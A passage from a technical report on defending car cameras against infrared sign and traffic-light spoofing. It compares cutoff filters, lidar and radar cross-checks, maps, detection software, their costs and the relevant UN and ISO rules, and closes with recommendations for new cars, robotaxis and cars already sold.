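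Reports from other vehicles are useful only if those vehicles were not fooled in the same way. An attacker can switch on an infrared display for one particular car, but reports from earlier cars would expose the attack. If an infrared lamp stays on all night, every car from the same maker without an infrared filter on its camera may report the same false sign, so a hundred matching reports would be little better than one. Reports from cars with filtered cameras would be much stronger evidence.

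A car can also infer a traffic light's colour from the vehicles around it. Lidar and radar can't detect colour, but they can measure which vehicles are moving. The light is probably green if cars in the same lane are driving through the junction, and probably red if traffic is crossing. This evidence is scarcest on empty roads at night, when infrared attacks work best.

The second, filtered camera described earlier is the best check against an infrared attack because it captures the same sign without the infrared light. It is also the only source in the table that is both up to date and available everywhere.

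Memory protects against attacks that hide signs but makes false signs persist longer. Wang and colleagues, who tested stickers on commercial cars, also recalculated the success rates of earlier attacks on research models to account for memory. Some rates of about 50–90% fell to at most 6.6%, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

Requiring more readings before a car stores a sign makes it less likely to store a false sign but more likely to miss a real one. In the earlier example, a hiding attack had a 10% chance of failing at each of 20 moments, so a car that needs only one correct reading has an 88% chance of storing the real sign. An attack with a 10% chance of creating a false sign at each moment has the same 88% chance of fooling that car. Requiring five matching readings reduces both figures to about 4%.

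A car can use different thresholds for different signs. One clear reading could be enough to store a stop sign or a lower speed limit, while a higher limit could require many readings and agreement with the map. An attacker could then slow the car down more easily than speed it up.

### Choosing a response

A disagreement rarely tells the car which source is wrong, so the response should depend on the cost of a mistake.

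| Response | Possible false red light | Possible missed stop sign | Possible false speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the camera | May send the car through a real red light | Reasonable if another source reports a stop sign | Keeps traffic moving, but may miss a new limit at roadworks |
| Slow gently | Allows more checks before the stop line | Allows a check for crossing traffic | Usually the best first step |
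| Alert the driver | Useful if the driver is attentive and has time | Often too late | Useful, since there is usually more time |
| Stop | The right default unless strong evidence contradicts the light | Safe at the junction and costs a few seconds | Dangerous in a moving lane |

Running a real red light is far worse than waiting at a false one. If it is 10,000 times worse, the car should stop unless the chance that the light is real is below about 1 in 10,000. A missing map entry alone doesn't justify driving on, but a light of the wrong size at a place with no junction might. Once the car has stopped, it has time to repeat the checks and ask a remote operator for help. It also needs a way to move on eventually, because otherwise a single lamp could keep it there indefinitely.

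A missed stop sign is different because the camera has no detection to check. The warning has to come from the map, the car's memory or the outline of the sign. Stopping adds only about nine seconds if the car brakes from 50 km/h at 2 metres per second squared, waits two seconds and accelerates back at the same rate. So the car should stop if any reliable source indicates a stop sign.

Alerting the driver suits infrared attacks well, because a driver who looks up can see at once that there is no red light. The driver also remains responsible in cars with driver assistance, according to the UN regulation published on EUR-Lex. But if the driver takes five seconds to look up, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 69 metres in that time, and a driverless car may have nobody to alert.

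Zimmer and colleagues argue that maps are a weak defence even when they are accurate. They expect a car that reads a 20 km/h sign to brake even if its map shows a limit of 80. They did not test this, but they are probably right, because a low limit posted at roadworks is often correct but missing from the map.

However, the argument applies mainly to false low limits. If an attack makes a 30 sign look like an 80 sign, a car that follows the lower of the camera and map values stays at 30, and the attack fails. If a stop sign looks like a speed limit but the map shows a stop sign, the car should brake. Using a map with a cautious rule therefore protects against the most dangerous misreadings but still lets an attacker slow cars down.

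How hard the car brakes then matters. The table shows a car slowing from 80 to 20 km/h, followed by a driver who starts to brake after 1.5 seconds:

| | Gentle braking, 1 m/s² | Hard braking, 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach 20 km/h | 16.7 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| Distance covered | 231 metres | 46 metres |
| Gap lost before the driver behind reacts | 1.1 metres | 5.6 metres |

Gentle braking gives the car many more seconds to find another sign, compare its speed with that of surrounding traffic or recognise the cones and barriers of real roadworks. If everyone else is driving at 80, a limit of 20 is unlikely. But the comparison can't distinguish a limit of 70 from one of 80, because many drivers exceed the limit.

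### How too much caution helps an attacker

If a car stops at every disagreement, an attacker can stop it with any infrared spot that disturbs the camera's reading, even without controlling the result. Yan and colleagues point out that a false red light can trap a car and even jam traffic. A car stopped in a moving lane may also be hit from behind, and an attacker could stop a particular person's car this way.

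Harmless errors, such as detector false alarms and outdated maps, could also stop a car several times a day. The car should therefore stop only if it can't rule out a red light or a stop sign, and preferably at the stop line, where other drivers expect it. If the speed limit is in dispute, the car should slow gently and avoid driving far below the speed of traffic unless it has other evidence of danger.

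The new UN rules on automated driving also include a draft provision against unreasonable disruption of traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a British proposal for explaining it, which would allow normal actions such as slowing for traffic lights, even if other drivers have to adjust their speed. By that standard, gentle slowing while the car checks a light should be acceptable, but repeated stops in a moving lane would be hard to defend.

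### What a safe stop requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep their lane automatically on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Such roads have few stop signs or traffic lights, so false speed limits are the main concern. The system must first ask the driver to take over and, if the driver doesn't respond, perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, which means stopping the car in the way that endangers people least.

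Possible stopping places include the hard shoulder, an emergency lane, the slowest lane and the car's own lane. The car may change lanes during the manoeuvre only if this reduces the risk. It normally has to wait at least three seconds before starting the lane change. It must signal with its indicators and then switch the hazard lights back on.

The car may also change lanes only if its sensors cover the front, sides and rear and no failure prevents a safe lane change. If it is stopping because it can no longer rely on its cameras, and it lacks enough lidar or radar coverage to the side and rear, it may have to stop in its own lane, which is what an attacker would want. The regulation does not normally treat the failure of a single sensor as severe, so a car that can no longer rely on one camera may be safer driving on slowly with its remaining sensors while the driver takes over.

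The UN adopted broader rules for fully automated cars on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The draft rules required a system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, and to detect and respond to relevant objects and events, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports. But Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no numerical performance limits and prescribed no particular technology. A carmaker therefore has to justify its own rule for a disputed sign or light.

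The draft also leaves the choice of stopping place partly open. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposal in which SAE International, an engineering standards body, points out that the draft neither defines an unsafe stopping place nor requires a report when a car completes its safe-stop procedure in one. The required reports might therefore omit a car that an attacker halts in a lane of moving traffic.

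Manufacturers must monitor their cars' performance on the road, according to UN News (2026). They could use this monitoring to record the place and time of every disagreement about a sign or light. An outdated map would cause the same disagreement for every car, day and night. An infrared attack would more likely affect only cars with cameras that lack infrared filters, mostly after dark, and the disagreements would stop when the attacker switched off the light.

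## Costs, and which defences suit which vehicle

In the 2021 infrared study, Wang and colleagues argued against cutoff filters largely because of their price. They put a vehicle camera at about $1,000 and a filter at $100 to $150, which would make the cameras 10% to 15% more expensive. Filters for a car with six cameras would cost $600 to $900. They expected makers to deliver more than 500,000 self-driving cars a year, so filters would cost makers $300 million to $450 million a year.

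These are prices for single items. The camera price comes from an online shop's page for an industrial depth camera starter kit, and the filter price comes from an optics supplier's catalogue. A carmaker that needs three million filters a year would pay far less for each.

### What a filter costs in volume

Carmakers and their suppliers don't publish what they pay for the filter inside a camera, but prices of cheap cameras suggest a rough upper limit. Raspberry Pi's Camera Module 3, which uses the Sony sensor from the filter test by Kühr and colleagues, launched in January 2023 at $25 with or without an infrared filter. If the filter cost more than a dollar or two, the company would probably have charged less for the version without it.

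A filter for a car has to survive years of heat and frost, and absorbing glass with a coating costs more than a coating alone, so $1 to $5 per camera is a reasonable assumption, though not a published figure. At that price, the yearly bill for 500,000 cars falls to between $3 million and $15 million.

### What lidar costs now

Wang and colleagues suggested using lidar, at about $5,000 per car, to make up for the night vision lost to a filter. That price also came from an online shop and is now far out of date. Hesai is a large Chinese lidar maker, and its quarterly filing *内幕消息截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) reports sales of $145.2 million from 729,673 lidars, an average of $199 each. In yuan, the average was 25% lower than a year earlier. Hesai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives an average of about $206 for the first half of the year, which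 is slightly too high for lidar alone because the revenue includes some robot parts.

The Chinese maker RoboSense charges even less. It sold 575,500 lidars in the third quarter, according to Gasgoo's *Robotics Nears Half of Revenue as RoboSense Reduces Reliance on Automakers* (2026). Its product revenue was 615 million yuan, according to *速腾聚创销量暴增210%毛利率却只剩3.7%* (2026) on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). That works out at about 1,070 yuan each, or $159 at the exchange rate in Hesai's filing, roughly half the average of a year before.

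| | Price of one part | Cost per car | Cost for 500,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six filters, catalogue price | $100 to $150 | $600 to $900 | $300 million to $450 million |
| Six filters, assumed volume price | $1 to $5 | $6 to $30 | $3 million to $15 million |
| One lidar, 2021 shop price | $5,000 | $5,000 | $2.5 billion |
| One lidar, Hesai's average | $199 | $199 | $100 million |
| One lidar, RoboSense's average | $159 | $159 | $80 million |

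Both lidar averages include small sensors for robots, so a long-range lidar for a car may cost more. The averages also exclude wiring, installation and the work of combining the data. Even so, the 2021 lidar price was about 25 times the current average. If buying filters in volume lowers their price by the same factor, each would cost $4 to $6, close to the top of the assumed range.

Sensors can also cost money after they are bought. RoboSense set aside about 119 million yuan in the third quarter, almost 18% of its revenue for the quarter, to replace the lidars in one carmaker's vehicles. It didn't name the carmaker or give the reason. 凤凰网 also reports that the carmaker Geely recalled nearly 93,000 cars in August 2026 because a production problem might have damaged a chip inside their lidars.

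### Radar, other sensors and engineering

Radar suppliers don't publish unit prices, but an ordinary forward radar probably costs a carmaker $50 to $100, or $25 million to $50 million for 500,000 cars. Sensors with separate infrared pixels have no public volume price either. They replace the existing sensor, so the added cost is only the difference in price, probably a few dollars, because the silicon is the same and only the filters over the pixels differ.

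Correcting the colours and retraining the networks could cost more than the parts. If this work cost $10 million, it would add $20 per car across 500,000 cars. For a robotaxi company with 5,000 vehicles, it would add $2,000 per vehicle, far more than the filters. A maker can avoid most of this cost by choosing the filter before it starts recording training images.

### What detection software costs to run

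Detection software needs no new parts, but its computing load varies greatly. An 8-megapixel camera at 30 frames per second produces 240 million pixels per second. If the detector for excess red and blue needs ten operations per pixel, it performs 2.4 billion operations per second. That would use about 0.002% of the capacity of a car computer capable of 100 trillion operations per second.

The shape counter needs much more computation because it relies on Segment Anything. The largest version of that network needs roughly 3 trillion multiplications, and as many additions, per image. Processing ten images per second would take about 60% of the same computer's capacity. Cropping the image to the sign first doesn't help much, because the software enlarges each image to a fixed size. A smaller version of the network would be faster, but a manufacturer would have to measure again how many attacks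 it catches.

False alarms can cost more than computing. In the earlier example, a car passed 100 signs a day and its speckle detector raised 2.7 false alarms. If a remote operator spends one minute on each and costs $30 an hour, that comes to about $490 per car per year. Six filters are a one-time cost of at most $30. The software is cheap only if the car handles the alarms itself, for instance by checking its map.

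### Is price or night vision the real obstacle?

The evidence suggests that some makers leave out filters to improve night vision rather than to save money. Sato and colleagues give better performance in night driving as the reason and don't mention price. Zimmer and colleagues mention high cost, but they cite the 2021 study for it, so the two studies provide only one price estimate, which is based on a catalogue.

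The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million when it weighs the costs and benefits of a safety measure. By that measure, filters for 500,000 cars would have to prevent 23 to 35 deaths to be worth the money at catalogue prices, but only one or two at the assumed volume prices, even without counting injuries and damage. A maker could still decide that the risk is too small, since no death from an infrared attack is publicly known, but it couldn't reasonably say that it can't afford the filters.

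Poorer night vision is still a fair objection to filters on cars with halogen headlamps, which lose the most light to a filter. For those cars, the proposal by Wang and colleagues to add lidar has become much more practical, because six filters and a lidar now cost roughly $205 to $230, compared with $5,600 to $5,900 at the prices they used. With LED headlamps the loss is small, and the main obstacle is the work of changing a camera already in production.

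### The dispute over camera-only driving

The industry has long argued over whether cars should have lidar and radar at all. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called lidar expensive and unnecessary at a company event in April 2019. In April 2021 he raised the problem of conflicting readings and wrote that cameras are more precise than radar, so it is better to improve the cameras than to combine the two. The following month Tesla began building the Model 3 and Model Y for North America without radar. In August 2025 Musk wrote that lidar and radar make a car less safe because it is unclear which sensor to trust when their readings conflict.

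The cost argument was strong in 2019 but is much weaker now. Hesai reports that the carmaker Li Auto now offers up to four Hesai lidars on a car in the 250,000-yuan class (about $37,000). At Hesai's average price, four lidars would cost about 2% of the car's price. Extra sensors still add faults, as Geely's recall shows.

The argument about conflicting readings is more serious. A car that brakes for the radar echo of a bridge may cause a crash. Every added sensor also needs rules for handling disagreements, and bad rules can be worse than having no second sensor. But leaving out the radar removes the disagreement while leaving any error in the camera image. If an infrared lamp makes the camera report a nonexistent vehicle, a camera-only car has consistent but wrong data. Lidar data would contradict the camera, giving the car a chance to detect the error.

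Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, takes the opposite view. In August 2024 it presented a vehicle with 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, saying their overlapping coverage helps the car in bad weather and provides backup. Waymo cares about cost too, since this vehicle had fewer sensors than the one before it. Mobileye has promoted a stricter form of backup since 2020, with one system that can drive on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar alone.

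When two systems fail independently, the chance that both fail at once is the product of their failure rates. If each makes a dangerous error in one hour out of 10,000, both are wrong in only one hour out of 100 million. This calculation no longer holds when an attacker deliberately causes the camera system's error. The chance that the other system is also wrong is then one in 10,000. That is still much better than relying on the camera alone, at least for objects that lidar and radar can detect.

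Hesai (2025) said that lidar was "rapidly becoming a standard feature" in driver assistance, and that its two largest customers in that market would fit it to all their 2026 models. A year later the company expected cars with more automation to need several lidars each, according to *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成 禾赛科技CFO樊鹏* (刘, 2026). Because Hesai sells lidar, its orders are better evidence than its forecasts. The orders show that many carmakers now find lidar affordable, but not that camera-only cars are unsafe.

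The two sides in the dispute over camera-only driving rarely cite security. Musk's arguments concern price and ordinary sensor errors, and Waymo's concern weather and backup. The infrared studies don't settle the dispute. They show that a camera without a filter is a weak basis for camera-only driving, but a filter corrects most of that weakness for much less than the price of a lidar, and a car with every kind of sensor still needs its cameras to read signs.

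### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, has been in force since January 2021, and the European Union has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. It requires manufacturers to have a system for managing cyber risks. For each type of vehicle, they must assess the risks, protect against them, test the protection and watch for new attacks after the sale.

An annex to UN Regulation 155 lists threats that every assessment must cover. One is the manipulation of information that a sensor collects, and the annex gives the example of using a magnet to mislead a gearbox sensor. An infrared lamp does much the same to a camera, so the regulation seems to cover it, although the list doesn't name infrared light. The manufacturer must also consider any other relevant risk. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires cars to comply with Regulation 155.

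ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard from 2021, describes how to do such an assessment. Engineers list what could go wrong, then rate the harm and how easy the attack would be. To rate ease, they can consider the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attacker needs. The lamp attack by Zimmer and colleagues would score as fairly easy on most of these. The equipment costs less than $50 and takes tens of seconds to set up, and the sign stands on a public road. But the attacker needs some skill and must be able to query the recognition software or something similar. Since the harm could be fatal, engineers assessing a filterless camera would probably rate the risk too high to ignore. The standard doesn't prescribe a particular remedy, and the manufacturer can reduce the risk, avoid it, share it or accept it with a justification.

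ISO 21448, from 2022, covers cars that are dangerous even though nothing has broken, but it excludes cybersecurity threats. It would apply if a roadside security camera's infrared lamp accidentally confused a car without a cutoff filter. A manufacturer could therefore assess the same false red light under ISO 21448 if a security lamp causes it, and under ISO/SAE 21434 if an attacker does. The same infrared lamp tests could serve both standards.

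None of these documents requires an infrared filter or a particular infrared test. The United States has no federal equivalent of Regulation 155. In voluntary guidance published in 2022, its road safety agency, NHTSA, asks manufacturers to consider altered road signs and blinded cameras, which are closer to infrared attacks than the UN's example of a magnet. A manufacturer can comply with all these documents and still sell a car with cameras unprotected against infrared, if it has assessed the risk and convinced the approval authority. With four infrared studies now published, a manufacturer would struggle to justify leaving the risk out of its assessment.

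### The defences compared

The costs in this table are for one car and, apart from lidar, are estimates.

| Defence | Attacks stopped | Evidence | Side effects | Cost | Retrofit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff filter in every camera | Most infrared attacks, but none in visible light | One direct test, plus well-established optics | Less light at night, mainly with halogen headlamps | $6 to $30, plus engineering | Only with a new camera |
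| Filtered camera beside an unfiltered one | The same for signs and traffic lights | Optics only | Needs alignment and a rule for disagreements | Tens of dollars for an extra camera | Difficult |
| Sensor with infrared pixels | Flags strong infrared and corrects moderate amounts | No test against attacks | Less detail | A few dollars | Only with a new camera |
| Detection software | Mainly the attack it was designed for | Four detectors, each tested on one kind of attack | False alarms | Development and computing | By software update |
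| Radar cross-check | Phantom moving vehicles | No test with infrared | Weak on stationary objects | $50 to $100 | If the car has radar |
| Lidar cross-check | Phantom vehicles and pedestrians | No test with infrared | May reject a real object if engineers set it badly | $160 to $200 per lidar | If the car has lidar |
| Map and cautious rules | Hidden stop signs and falsely raised speed limits | Reasoning, not tests | Needless slowing where the map is wrong | Small if the car has a map | By software update |

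The filter is the only defence in the table that protects the detection of signs, traffic lights and solid objects. Lidar costs several times as much and protects only the detection of solid objects, but it also helps in glare and darkness when there is no attack. A carmaker can therefore justify lidar on ordinary driving safety alone and get the protection against phantoms at little extra cost.

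### A new camera-only car

Suppose a maker is designing a car with six cameras, LED headlamps and no lidar or radar, and expects to sell 500,000 a year. It should fit a cutoff filter to every camera from the start. The filters cost at most $30 a car, and the networks are trained on filtered images, so they won't need retraining for the filters later.

The three forward cameras should have the better filter, with absorbing glass and an optical density of 3, because the vehicle uses them to recognise signs and traffic lights. An ordinary filter is probably enough for the side and rear cameras. The maker should confirm the choice with the bench test and night drives past pedestrians in dark clothing.

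If the maker has another $100 to spend, a forward radar would help confirm moving vehicles, and an extra unfiltered or thermal camera would help find pedestrians. Neither should replace the filter, which already deals with most of the infrared threat, so the maker can choose between them on ordinary safety grounds. For $200 the maker could add a lidar, which would also expose phantoms made with visible light.

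Detection software is much less useful in this car because little infrared reaches the sensor, so most of the remaining alarms would be false. Visible lasers and projections could still fool the cameras, but a driver who is watching the road can see them. If the maker later wants to let the driver look away, it will lose that safeguard and have a much stronger reason to add a second kind of sensor.

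### A robotaxi with lidar and radar

A robotaxi company has already paid for the sensors that can expose a phantom vehicle. Its first job is to make sure the software uses them to cross-check the cameras in every function. This takes engineering and track tests but no new parts. The tests must also show that the cross-check doesn't dismiss real pedestrians.

The cameras still need filters for traffic lights and signs. With 13 cameras at $5 each, filters cost $65 per vehicle, or $325,000 for a fleet of 5,000. Engineering costs more, at $10 million. The company can reduce that by filtering only the cameras that read traffic lights and signs, and by adding the filters when it introduces its next vehicle, because it will have to recalibrate the cameras then anyway. Lidar can make up for some of the lost range in detecting pedestrians.

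Until then, a detailed map offers considerable protection, but it cannot provide the current colour of a real traffic light or the speed limit at new roadworks. A filtered camera is most useful in these cases, so fitting even one to each vehicle would be worthwhile.

The company can also compare detections from its vehicles at the same junction. One lamp may cause errors in every vehicle with the same cameras, so the comparison would be much more informative if a few vehicles had infrared-filtered cameras.

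A robotaxi has no driver to notice a visible-light attack, which infrared filters don't block, so it needs cross-checks even with perfect filters. It also depends on remote operators to get moving again after a false red light, so the company should budget for their time before installing a detector with frequent false alarms.

### Cars already sold

The owner of a vulnerable car can't add a filter, and the maker can do so only by replacing the camera. If a new forward unit with three filtered cameras costs $100, and fitting and calibrating it costs another $150, replacing the units in 500,000 cars would cost $125 million. Fitting the filters in the factory would have cost $1.5 million to $7.5 million.

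The maker should first run the bench test to find out which models and production years are exposed. It should then add the cautious rules for speed limits and stop signs, which it can send as a software update. These rules cause little harm when there is no attack, unlike a detector that brakes at every alarm.

The detector for excess red and blue needs little computing power, so it can run on older cars with RGGB cameras. At first it should only record its alarms. After a few months, the carmaker would know how often halogen headlamps and security cameras trigger it on ordinary roads, which no published test shows. The carmaker could then decide whether an alarm should make the car check its map or slow gently.

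Replacing the camera makes most sense when the car is already in the workshop. A technician often has to recalibrate the forward camera after fitting a new windscreen, so replacing the camera at the same time mainly adds the cost of the part. If 5% of cars get a new windscreen each year, about 23% would have the filtered camera after five years. However, the maker would have to maintain software for two kinds of camera.

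A full recall would be justified if tests showed that an inexpensive lamp could make a particular model run stop signs, or if attacks began on the road. Geely's free replacement of lidars shows that carmakers can replace sensors on that scale when they have to. At $250 a car, a camera recall for the same 93,000 cars would cost about $23 million. While owners wait for the new part, the maker could stop the car from speeding up on its own in response to a sign after dark, and have it ask the driver to confirm the new limit instead.
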